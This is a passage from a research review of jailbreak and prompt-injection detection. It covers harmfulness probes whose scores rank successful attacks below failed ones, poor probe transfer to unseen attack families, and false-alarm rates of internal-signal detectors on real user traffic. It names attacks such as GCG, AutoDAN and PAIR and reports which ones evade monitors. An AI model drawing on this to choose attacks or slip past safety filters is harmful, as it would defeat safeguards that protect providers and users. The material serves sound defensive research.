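A developer could use this score to block requests. Luo and colleagues chose a threshold that gave 5% false positives on separate harmless prompts, and measured 5.7% on another set. They also tried a threshold set for 10% false positives. The table shows the results of applying both thresholds to the 100 wrapped harmful requests.

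| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 27 | 73 | 100 | 27% |
| Stopped, 5% budget | 4 | 31 | 35 | 11% |
| Passed, 5% budget | 23 | 42 | 65 | 35% |
| Passed, 10% budget | 19 | 14 | 33 | 58% |

The filter stops 42% of the attacks that would have failed and 15% of those that would have succeeded. The requests that pass are therefore more likely to produce harmful answers, even though the number of harmful answers falls from 27 to 23. The filter still stops more than twice as many successful attacks as random blocking would with the same rate of false alarms.

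The rise from 27% to 35% depends on every request in the example being harmful. When Luo and colleagues added an equal number of wrapped harmless requests, the share of harmful answers rose only from 13.5% to about 14.2%. In ordinary traffic, the share would probably fall. For example, if these 100 attacks arrived among 99,900 harmless requests and the filter stopped 5.7% of the harmless ones, it would fall from 0.027% to 0.024%. But when a harmful request passes the filter, its low score is no reason to expect the model to refuse it.

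The reversed ranking also accounts for only part of the filter's failure. At the 5% budget, Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of the missed successes to requests that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper. They attribute 23% to the general drop in scores after wrapping and 24%, or about five attacks, to the reversal. At the 10% budget, the share due to the reversal rises to 53%.

### Why the score can reverse

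A model that refuses when it registers harm will answer mainly the harmful requests that it registers weakly. A harmfulness detector also tends to give those requests low scores. Suppose three harmless requests score 0, 1 and 2, while five harmful ones score 1.5, 3, 5, 6 and 7. If the model refuses everything above 4, it answers the harmful requests at 1.5 and 3. The intent AUROC, which compares harmful requests with harmless ones, is 14/15, or 0.93, because only one pair is in the wrong order. The outcome AUROC, which compares the harmful requests the model answers with those it refuses, is 0, because both answered requests score below all the refused ones.

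This can happen even if the detector does not measure the refusal signal exactly, as long as higher scores go with more refusals among harmful requests. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found such a relation in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Every request received the same attack, a weak opening phrase placed at the start of the model's reply. The model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. A harmfulness probe predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best layer, so its AUROC for predicting a successful attack would be 0.37 and 0.28. The length of the request and its number of alarming words barely predicted whether the model refused.

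*Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) had already reported that successful attacks usually moved prompts further towards harmless ones than failed attacks did, though not consistently in Gemma 7B. Ball and colleagues' results showed that this relation need not hold between attack types.

Another possible explanation is that some goals labelled harmful are mild, so the model answers them and the detector correctly gives them low scores. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that jailbreak test sets contain "harmful" prompts that are not really harmful. Luo and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for the wrapper and each goal's plain score and plain outcome, and higher scores still predicted attack failure. But the plain score is an imperfect measure of how harmful a goal is, so mild goals could still explain part of the effect.

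Differences between wrappers explain another part of the reversal. A wrapper that lowers scores and works unusually well produces a reversal even when scores don't predict which of its own prompts will succeed. After Luo and colleagues removed the average difference between wrappers, the outcome AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333, still clearly below chance. Successful attacks had a lower average score than failed ones within all five wrappers, but three wrappers had only two successes each.

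The reversal also does not depend on the inserted vectors. The outcome AUROC stayed below chance when rare tokens replaced the learned vectors and when attention was read without inserting anything. It also stayed below chance after correcting for prompt length, since a longer prompt can draw attention away from any fixed position. Another detector compared the model's leaning towards refusal words and agreement words at each layer, and its outcome AUROC was 0.248. It is the closest of these detectors to a refusal-direction probe. The matched test did not include a difference-of-means direction, so a reversal in such a probe is likely but not established.

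### Other models, attacks and judges

Luo and colleagues gave the same 100 wrapped harmful requests to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and built a separate detector for each model. Each model's own detector had an outcome AUROC of 0.078 for Qwen and 0.470 for Mistral. The Qwen figure depends on only 10 successes. Mistral answered 68 of the harmful requests without a wrapper and 70 with one, so its result is weak evidence about what makes a jailbreak work. When all three detectors were tested on all three models, six of the nine results were significantly below chance and none were significantly above it.

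They then tested stronger attacks on Llama. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, many-shot prompting puts many examples of compliance before the request, and AutoDAN-Turbo builds a store of strategies as it searches. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama Guard 3 judged successful, and the outcome AUROC according to two judges.

| Attack | Success rate | Outcome AUROC, Llama Guard 3 | Outcome AUROC, Qwen3-14B |
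|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| PAIR | 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Luo and colleagues say that the reversal persists across seven attack families, but these figures don't fully support that. The reversal is clear under both judges for GCG and AutoDAN. For many-shot prompting and PAIR, the score is close to uninformative, and for two other attacks the result depends on the judge. The head measurements in Llama-2-7B suggested that PAIR's prompts succeed by outweighing the refusal signal. If so, a low score would not indicate a successful attack, which could explain PAIR's result. But GCG also left the refusal head at full strength in that model, and it shows one of the strongest reversals here.

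No result in the table is significantly above chance, and the pooled outcome AUROC is 0.313, with a 95% interval from 0.212 to 0.422. However, the 23 results across models and attacks are not independent because they reuse the same 200 goals. Luo and colleagues estimate that they are equivalent to about 2.5 independent results. In the main experiment, which had 27 successes, the interval is from 0.109 to 0.343. That is enough to reject the idea that a good intent score must also predict success, but not to estimate the size of the reversal for another model or attack.

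The outcome labels are another source of doubt. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "success" can mean anything from a failure to refuse to a correct and complete set of harmful instructions. Luo and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to count only substantive and actionable help, and it found 14 successes, all among the 27 that Llama Guard found. The outcome AUROC was 0.220 under both judges.

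Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that their labels are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges on 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and found that high agreement did not reliably go with high accuracy. Random labelling errors would tend to pull the outcome AUROC towards 0.5, so they could not explain a figure of 0.220, but errors related to the score could. For example, if both judges wrongly marked harmless answers to mild requests as harmful, those answers would be counted as successful attacks with low scores. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) warns that judges can respond to surface features instead of content, and Luo and colleagues did not have humans check their labels.

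### Training on outcomes

Despite the reversal, the model's internal state may still contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same attention values, labelling each harmful request by whether the attack succeeded. They kept all versions of a goal together when splitting the data, so the classifier was never tested on a goal it had trained on.

| Test of the outcome-trained classifier | Outcome AUROC |
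|---|---|
| Wrapped harmful requests, new goals | 0.930 |
| Same, with one wrapper family left out of training | 0.875 |
| WildJailbreak, a public set of more varied attacks | 0.725 |

If this classifier blocked 35 of the 100 wrapped requests, as many as the harmfulness filter did, about 4 successful attacks would pass instead of 23.

Part of the classifier's accuracy comes from identifying which wrappers work. A predictor that uses only each wrapper's success rate reaches about 0.77. Under Qwen3's labels, the classifier scores 0.883, but there are too few successes to show that it predicts anything beyond the wrapper. The WildJailbreak result of 0.725 does not have this problem, because its prompts do not come from five templates. On WildJailbreak, the harmfulness score had an outcome AUROC of 0.359, and the best classifier using only the words of the prompt reached 0.651. But the 0.725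 comes from training and testing on different parts of WildJailbreak, so it does not show that a classifier trained on the five templates would work on new attacks.

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result from hidden states. They applied one attack to 50 harmful requests in Llama-2-13B under six system prompts, five of which gave the model a personality. A logistic-regression probe at the last input token predicted whether the attack would succeed with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976. The AUROC fell to 0.890 when the system prompts instead gave the model practical roles that users had shared online, such as a maths teacher. The higher figures may be somewhat inflated, because the same request could appear in training under one personality and in testing under another.

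Outcome labels also go out of date more easily than labels for harmful intent. The same 100 wrapped requests succeeded 27 times on Llama, 70 times on Mistral and 10 times on Qwen. In an experiment by Park and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, changing only the system prompt raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. A developer who changes the model or its system prompt can keep the old intent labels, but has to generate and judge new answers to update the outcome labels.

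An outcome-trained classifier cannot replace a harmfulness detector either. The tests above contain only harmful requests, so they do not measure false alarms on harmless ones, which the model also readily answers. If harmless requests never lead to harmful answers, the probability that a monitor needs is

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = P(H=1 \mid x)\; P(Y=1 \mid H=1,\, x).$$

A harmfulness detector estimates the probability that a request is harmful, and an outcome-trained classifier estimates the probability that it succeeds if it is harmful. The product of the two is the probability of a harmful answer. For example, a request with a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of success if harmful has a 9% chance of producing a harmful answer, and so does a request with a 10% chance of being harmful and a 90% chance of success.

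### When the ranking of attacks matters

Luo and colleagues agree that the harmfulness score detects harmful requests, as it was built to do. They criticize the inference from a request's intent to the attack's outcome. The ranking among harmful requests would not matter if a monitor could stop nearly all of them. Llama Guard 3, used as a prompt filter, had an outcome AUROC of only 0.507, but the published figures imply that it flagged 99 of the 100 wrapped harmful requests, including all 27 successful attacks. It also flagged 31 of the 100 wrapped harmless requests. A reversed ranking is a problem when a tight limit on false alarms forces the monitor to let many harmful requests through.

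Intent validity also needs its own tests. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful requests, in Base64 or a simple cipher, their score distinguished these from unencoded harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded both classes, the AUROC fell to about 0.51, because the score had detected the encoding rather than the harm. A simple statistic on the mix of characters, which doesn't use a language model, did even better on the first test, at 0.997 or above.

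Another reply is that flagging failed attempts helps a provider find abusive accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses the company may prohibit, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocking a user's identifier after a high-confidence violation. Attackers often fail several times before they succeed. If a filter flags 42.5% of failed attempts, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who fails three times has an 81% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The real chance is probably lower, because reworded versions of the same request tend to get similar scores.

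False alarms also do more harm when a provider acts against accounts. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* lists 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned decisions for January to June 2026, across bans for all kinds of violation. A provider that uses weak evidence of this sort would do better to require several flags or a closer review before it bans anyone.

Failed attacks matter much less when the goal is to block individual answers. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) argue in *JailbreaksOverTime* that missing an ineffective jailbreak does little harm because the model already resists it. When an answer looks harmful, their monitor extracts the suspected wrapper from the prompt and tests it with ten other harmful requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output and 81.5% of all attempts. It detects successful attacks more often because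 it starts from the answer. For the same reason, it cannot block a request before the model responds, though it can warn the provider about a new wrapper.

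## Whether probes transfer to unseen attack families

Probes that do well on familiar attacks often do much worse on new ones. They also fail on new collections of plain harmful requests, which contain no jailbreak. A probe can therefore fail on a new attack for reasons other than a different internal route, although some researchers take such failures as evidence that different attacks work through different routes.

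### Leaving out one attack method

Kirch and colleagues ran the most direct test. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and gave five chat models both the resulting prompts and the original requests. Each probe took the last prompt token's hidden states, averaged over all layers, and predicted whether an automatic judge would count the attempt as a success. One probe was a logistic regression, and the other two were non-linear (an MLP with eight hidden units and a small transformer).

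The first test used equal numbers of successes and failures and split the prompts at random, so the training and test data contained the same attack methods. The second used the ten most successful methods, leaving out each in turn for testing and training on the other nine. The table gives the accuracy for each test, averaged over the ten left-out methods in the second.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Linear, known methods | Linear, unseen method | MLP, unseen method | Transformer, unseen method |
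|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5.6% | 77% | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 87% | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.8% | 83% | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral 8B | 35.9% | 89% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 81% | 41% | 51% | 48% |

The averages for unseen methods appear to include one probe trained with no method left out, so the true figures are probably slightly lower. Accuracy also varied widely between probes. In Llama 3.1 8B, about a third of the linear probes exceeded 80% accuracy, while the rest averaged about 50% or less. Probes transferred consistently well only in Ministral, a Mistral model without explicit safety fine-tuning.

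Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit distinct features of the prompt. They say there may still be universal features that these probes cannot detect.

Kirch and colleagues then steered the models with the probes to test whether the features the probes had learned affect behaviour. Linear steering adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector to every token's state at the middle layer. Non-linear steering uses gradient descent to adjust the states so that the probe's output moves towards a target. On 100 plain harmful requests, the unsteered models complied 21.0% of the time on average. Steering with the non-linear MLP probe could raise this to 41.0% or lower it to 4.8%, compared with 27.8% and 15.2% for the linear probe. The researchers infer that the features behind jailbreak success are non-linear.

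That inference depends on how the probes were trained. With probes from the middle layer alone, linear steering raised compliance to 33.4% and MLP steering to only 22.0%, and the linear probe was also better at lowering compliance. Answers in these runs had to be coherent, but general ability was not checked for changes. On known methods, the linear probes were at least as accurate as the MLPs in every model.

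Steering also cannot show that each method has its own features, because every steering probe was trained on many methods at once. If anything, the effect on plain requests suggests that the methods have something in common.

### Other reasons for a probe to fail

A probe with an accuracy below 50% may still rank the new attacks well. There are 300 requests and each held-out set has 300 prompts, so each set presumably contains every request under one method and is not balanced between successes and failures. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method succeeded more than about 14% of the time. Suppose 30 of 300 attempts succeed, the successes score between 5 and 6, the failures score between 3 and 4, and the threshold learned from other methods is 2. The probe predicts success every time, so its accuracy is 10%, but its AUROC is 1, and raising the threshold to 4.5 would make every prediction correct.

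The high accuracy on known methods may also overstate what the probes learned. If one method succeeds on 90% of requests and another on 10%, a probe can be right 90% of the time just by identifying the method. That would give it no basis for predictions about a third method. Success rates did vary widely on Ministral, where one persona prompt succeeded more than 90% of the time and the median method succeeded 26% of the time.

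Ministral's probes may also have transferred better simply because they had more training data. Attacks on Ministral succeeded so often that its balanced test set contained 1,138 prompts, compared with 197 to 498 for the other models, and its training set was proportionally larger. The other models' probes may have been trained on too few successful attacks to learn anything general.

A developer has reason to care which explanation is right, because each calls for a different repair.

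| Possible cause | Change that should restore transfer |
|---|---|
| The new method uses a different internal route | Training on a method with the same route, even if its wording is different |
| The probe learned wording or format | Adding negative examples with the same wording or format |
| Training contained too few successes | Adding successes from the same methods |
| The token or layer is a poor place to read | Reading a different token or layer, with the same data |
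| The new method shifts all the scores | Setting a new threshold |

Kirch and colleagues could easily test the third row by cutting Ministral's training data to the size of Llama 3.2's and checking whether transfer gets worse.

Their test also holds out individual methods, which are narrower than families. The ten most successful methods on Llama 3.1 8B include three persona prompts and two kinds of prefix injection. A probe tested on one persona prompt had probably been trained on the other two, so holding out all three together would be a harder test.

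### Leaving out whole datasets

Other researchers train probes to detect malicious prompts, whether or not the model complies. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary emails and questions, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes. The main probe was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the user's message.

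With random splits, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the one left out, the AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. The drops for three other models ranged from 8.0 points (Gemma-3-27B) to 16.5 points (Qwen-3.5-2B).

Random splits are easy partly because many datasets contain only one class. All of the Enron emails are benign and all of the AdvBench requests are malicious, so a probe can label these prompts correctly by recognising their source. A classifier trained on hidden states from the same layer identified the source dataset correctly 89.1% of the time. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts, so single-class datasets are only part of the explanation.

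Differences between attack families do not explain the failures. When Fomin held out each dataset, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Both datasets consist of harmful requests without jailbreak wrappers, so the misses cannot come from an unfamiliar jailbreak route. However, HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, a different kind of harm from most of AdvBench.

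Some of the HarmBench misses are probably due to Fomin's fixed threshold, a probability of 0.5. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, also left HarmBench out of training and probed the same layer of the same model. They compared scores on HarmBench with scores on a fixed pool of benign prompts, without a threshold, and found an AUROC of 0.81. The training data differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but a probe can evidently score many of these requests higher than benign ones and still not flag them.

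Removing the information that identifies a dataset did not improve accuracy on unseen datasets overall. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Detection improved by 21.4 points on one set of injected emails but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of injections against tool-using models. The directions that identify a dataset therefore overlap with those that identify malicious prompts, so a developer cannot remove the dataset information without risking worse detection.

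Six other standard corrections, such as reweighting the training examples, also failed to close the gap. Fomin found 14 sparse-autoencoder features whose usefulness depended on the dataset, but removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that such shortcuts cause the drop.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes respond to wording. They trained each probe on last-layer activations at the last token, using one malicious dataset and one benign dataset. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached 99.5% on prompts from those two sources but caught only 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 41.7% of AdvBench prompts. Across seven models, the best detection rate on HarmBench was 30.5%, and one probe detected nothing.

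Fomin got 90.8% on AdvBench with the same model after training on all the other datasets at once, whereas these probes were trained on only one kind of malicious prompt. The difference in results suggests that variety in the training data matters a great deal.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of the harmless prompts, false alarms fell from 79% to 4% for Llama-3.1-8B on the AdvBench prompts. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

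These are good tests for false alarms. They don't show whether the probes would still catch a harmful request after the same rewording, because Wang and colleagues reworded only the harmless versions. If the probes responded to structure alone, they would miss the reworded harmful request.

Wang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier based on words and short phrases scored above 95% on most pairs of familiar datasets. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording, though the probe may not use the same cues. A probe on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the model has done very little processing, is stronger evidence that probes can rely on such cues. It reached 97.9% on familiar data but 23.3% on AdvBench. High accuracy on familiar datasets is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects harm.

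Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, also corrected the training data. They used AgentDojo, a simulation in which a model carries out tasks in banking, office, Slack and travel applications. The attacker hides an instruction in something the model reads, such as an email. A probe checks the model's activations just before each action and should raise an alarm if the latest material the model read contained an injection.

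The standard test compares those moments with other moments in the same attacked conversations. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer, so a classifier can do well on the test without using hidden states. A logistic regression on seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest text, scored an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications.

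Kale and Vishwanath therefore built a clean twin for each attack, the same moment of the same task without the injection. They also built look-alikes, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They added both to the training data as negatives, along with other moments from clean conversations. The training data also gained some attacks without the formatting. The table gives medians over six models, and the percentages use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

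| Classifier and training data | AUROC, attack against twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | AUROC against twin, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 0.90 |
| Better-regularised probe, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Same probe, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 0.92 |

The first probe scored 0.99 on the standard test. Its drop to 0.87 measures how much it relied on the conversation around the attack. The new classifier accounts for nearly half of the recovery to 0.98, and the matched negatives account for the rest. The data affected false alarms much more than the classifier did.

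Adding clean examples reduced false alarms more when they came from the same moments as the attacks. Adding these twins to the standard data cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%, with the same classifier and layer.

In applications outside the training data, training the probe with matched negatives still removed most false alarms but barely improved its ranking of inputs. At the fixed threshold, this probe caught only 58% of attacks without the special formatting, while the standard probe caught 95%. Removing a shortcut can therefore reduce detection in a new setting, at least until the developer chooses a new threshold.

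Unlike jailbreaks, these injections usually contain instructions for an ordinary action that the user did not request. But the same method is easy to apply to jailbreaks. For a role-play jailbreak, the look-alike is a harmless request in the same role-play, as in the matched pairs that Chowdhury and colleagues used to study refusal.

Kirch and colleagues use the same 300 requests with every attack method, so a request's topic cannot explain why a probe fails on a particular method. The wording that a method adds around the request is also a surface cue, and it could still explain the failure.

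### The token that the probe reads

A probe on the last token is sensitive to how a prompt ends, and attack methods end their prompts in different ways. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, measured this sensitivity with ordinary typos. In Llama-3.1-8B, misspelling "France" in a question about its capital rotated the state at the end of the message by 44 degrees, although the model still answered "Paris". The average angle between unrelated prompts in their sample was about 35 degrees.

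If a state has length $R$ and rotates by an angle $\theta$ without changing length, it moves a distance

$$2R\sin(\theta/2).$$

At 44 degrees, this is about $0.75R$. Ten tokens after a typo, the average rotation was 4.7 degrees, or about $0.08R$. A typo therefore disrupts a probe most when the probe reads a token close to it.

David and colleagues trained five kinds of probe to detect malicious prompts in a collection of 29 datasets. They then added about three small errors near the end of each test prompt, or misspelled every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's true-positive rate fell, at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column shows each probe's average AUROC without typos on seven datasets, each left out of training in turn.

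| Tokens read | Loss, errors near the end | Loss, errors throughout | AUROC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token (linear) | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.81 |
| Average of last 16 (linear) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.86 |
| All, averaged (MLP) | 0.3 | 16.8 | 0.84 |
| All, weighted by attention | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.92 |
| All, highest values | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.88 |

The three typos near the end of the prompt cut the last-token probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. An MLP, which is a more powerful classifier, did no better on the same token, losing 12.5 points. Reading more tokens almost eliminated the loss. The choice of token may well explain part of the failure that Kirch and colleagues found, because all their probes read the last token, and a jailbreak wrapper can change the end of a prompt far more than three typos do.

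The choice of probe cannot fully explain the poor transfer between datasets. The last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data, so even the best of the five probes lost a good deal on unseen datasets. The best probe's advantage over the last-token probe also nearly disappeared when David and colleagues pooled the scores from all seven datasets (0.81 against 0.80). The best probe ranked prompts well within each dataset, but its scores shifted from one dataset to the next. On a harmless collection of tool-use conversations, all five probes raised false alarms on more than 97% of the examples.

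No single token position is best for probing every dataset. In Fomin's experiments, moving the probe from the last token of the user's message to the last template token raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on the injected emails from 71% to 29%. The layer seems to matter less. Moving from layer 31 to layer 27 changed average accuracy by half a point, and Wang and colleagues found poor transfer from the first, middle and last layers.

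### Where transfer works

David and Fomin report some of the best transfer between sources. They computed a direction for malicious prompts from several sources and tested it on another. The AUROC was 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B, but 0.74 in Gemma-4-12B. They then added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the model's state at the end of that instruction. Gemma's AUROC rose to 0.93.

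The monitor can discard this instruction before the model writes its reply, so the reply does not change. The instruction also keeps the last few tokens that the probe reads constant, which makes the probe less sensitive to how the user's message ends. David and colleagues had already shown that adding about 30 tokens of neutral text reduced the loss caused by typing errors from 12.0 points to 0.6.

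A fixed ending does not explain the whole benefit. David and Fomin tested probes in Llama on nine malicious datasets, leaving each out of training in turn. Adding a fact about the ocean left the average AUROC almost unchanged, while adding an instruction to classify the message raised it by 3.8 points. An instruction to label the message "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, raised it by 3.6 points, so the request to classify mattered more than the names of the classes. The tests used the same pool of benign prompts for every malicious dataset, so these figures do not show how the probes would treat an unfamiliar kind of harmless text.

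The result fits another finding by Wang and colleagues. When asked whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly, including the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts on which the probes had failed. The models could identify harmful prompts, but the probes had not learned a direction that isolated the harm. A developer may therefore get better transfer by asking the model to judge whether a prompt is safe before the probe reads the model's activations.

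Kale and Vishwanath also found that hidden states helped detect injections in new applications. They compared their probe with a classifier that used only the words of the latest text. With thresholds set on the training applications, the probe caught 82% of the injections that had fooled the model, and the word classifier caught 38%. With thresholds set on the new application's own traffic, the word classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. The probe did better with the training thresholds because its scores stayed comparable between applications.

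Most of these successes use labels for what the prompt contains, but detectors trained on whether an attack succeeded can also transfer. The Ministral probes used attack-success labels, as did the classifier by Luo and colleagues, which also worked on an unseen wrapper family. The successes also used different layers. David and Fomin read late layers, Kale and Vishwanath favoured middle ones, and Kirch and colleagues averaged over all layers.

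Varied training data is the most consistent common factor among the probes that transferred. They were trained on data from many sources, on thousands of successful attacks, or on harmful and harmless examples in the same format. No experiment has yet changed only the label while keeping the prompts and the classifier fixed, so the label's effect on transfer remains uncertain.

### The argument for distinct routes

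The earlier picture of a shared part and a peculiar part shows how different the routes would have to be to cause such poor transfer. Suppose that, under method $j$, successful prompts differ from failed ones by an average shift $s + u_j$, with $s$ shared, $u_j$ peculiar to the method, and the same assumptions as before. A difference-of-means probe trained on $k$ methods then has the direction

$$w \propto s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j.$$

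On a method it has seen, success raises the score in proportion to $\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2/k$. On a new method, the rise is proportional to $\lVert s\rVert^2$ alone. The new method therefore keeps a fraction

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2/k}$$

of the separation. With nine training methods and half of each shift's squared length in the shared part, the fraction is 0.9. If only a tenth is shared, it is still 0.5.

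Training on nine methods thus averages away most of what is specific to each one. Distinct routes could explain accuracies near 50% only if successful attacks under different methods shared very little. The attack vectors that Ball and colleagues computed had much more in common. But those vectors compare attacked prompts with plain ones, and the difference between successful and failed attacks could be more specific to each method. Logistic regression can also rely on method-specific features more heavily than a difference of means does.

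The transfer results from Kirch and colleagues are therefore weak evidence on their own that attacks take distinct routes. The measurements of refusal, harmfulness and affirmation inside the models are better evidence, because they record what each attack changes and don't depend on a trained probe failing to transfer.

Comparing probes trained on different attacks could test the two main explanations for transfer, internal routes and wording. GCG and PAIR had the same effect on the refusal and affirmation heads of Llama-2-7B, although their wording is very different. DeepInception is readable prose like PAIR, but it suppressed the refusal head. A probe trained to predict the success of GCG should therefore work better on PAIR than one trained on DeepInception if internal routes determine transfer, and worse if wording does. The comparison would need equal numbers of successes from each attack,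 to rule out an effect of the amount of data, and AUROC instead of accuracy, to rule out an effect of a shifted threshold.

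## Thresholds, false alarms and coverage of each attack family

A deployed monitor needs a threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable on the harmless prompts its users send. A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at such a threshold, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes did. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals and a simpler one based on how predictable the text is. They ran twelve attack families on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna). When thresholds were meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, they flagged up to 30% of those from real users. With false alarms limited to 1%, every internal detector caught less than half of the attacks on average.

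### How each detector scores a prompt

The linear probe is a logistic regression trained on hidden states from 800 benign and 800 plainly malicious prompts. Its training data contained no jailbreaks, so all twelve families were new to it.

HiddenDetect is close to a refusal-direction probe. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, designed it for models that take images as well as text. At each layer it converts the last token's hidden state $h_\ell$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary, using the model's output matrix $W_U$. It then computes

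$$F_\ell = \cos\big(W_U h_\ell,\; r\big),$$

where $r$ has a 1 for each refusal word, such as "sorry" or "cannot", and a 0 for every other word. The final score adds up $F_\ell$ over a range of layers.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's output. It pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient of the model's loss on that reply. Unsafe prompts produce similar gradients in certain rows and columns of the weight matrices, and GradSafe finds these rows and columns using just two safe and two unsafe examples. It scores a new prompt by the average cosine similarity between its gradients and the unsafe gradients in those rows and columns. Computing gradients takes extra time, and GradSafe was the slowest filter tested in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), at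 about 41 milliseconds per prompt.

MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a new prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, it ranks the references by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If it used three instead of ten, and the six nearest references were benign, malicious, benign, malicious, malicious and benign, in that order, the benign ranks would be 1, 3 and 6, which average 3.3. The average would be 2 if the three nearest references were all benign.

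The averages from all layers go to an isolation forest, an algorithm that splits data with random cuts and treats a point as unusual if it takes only a few cuts to isolate it. The forest learns only from benign prompts, so a high MTK score means that a prompt is unusual, not necessarily malicious.

The simpler detector is windowed perplexity, which Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested as a defence against optimised suffixes. It divides the prompt into short windows $W$ and scores the least predictable one:

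$$s(x) = \max_W \; -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

An unreadable suffix scores high because the model gives each of its tokens a low probability.

Tehabsim and colleagues set every detector's threshold in the same way, as a quantile of its scores on benign prompts.

### When the benign prompts change

They set thresholds with 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training models. They then measured false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed into an online chatbot. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that each detector flagged with a false-alarm budget of 5%.

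| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With so few calibration prompts, chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 results were higher than that. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 results were above 5%.

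The most likely explanation for the gap is that real users' prompts differ from curated instructions in ways that affect these detectors' scores. MTK and the linear probe also used Dolly prompts as benign references, so other Dolly prompts tend to get unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low. GradSafe and windowed perplexity had no Dolly references, so this can't explain their results. Sample size doesn't explain the gap either, because MTK raised fewer false alarms when calibrated on an equally small sample of ToxicChat.

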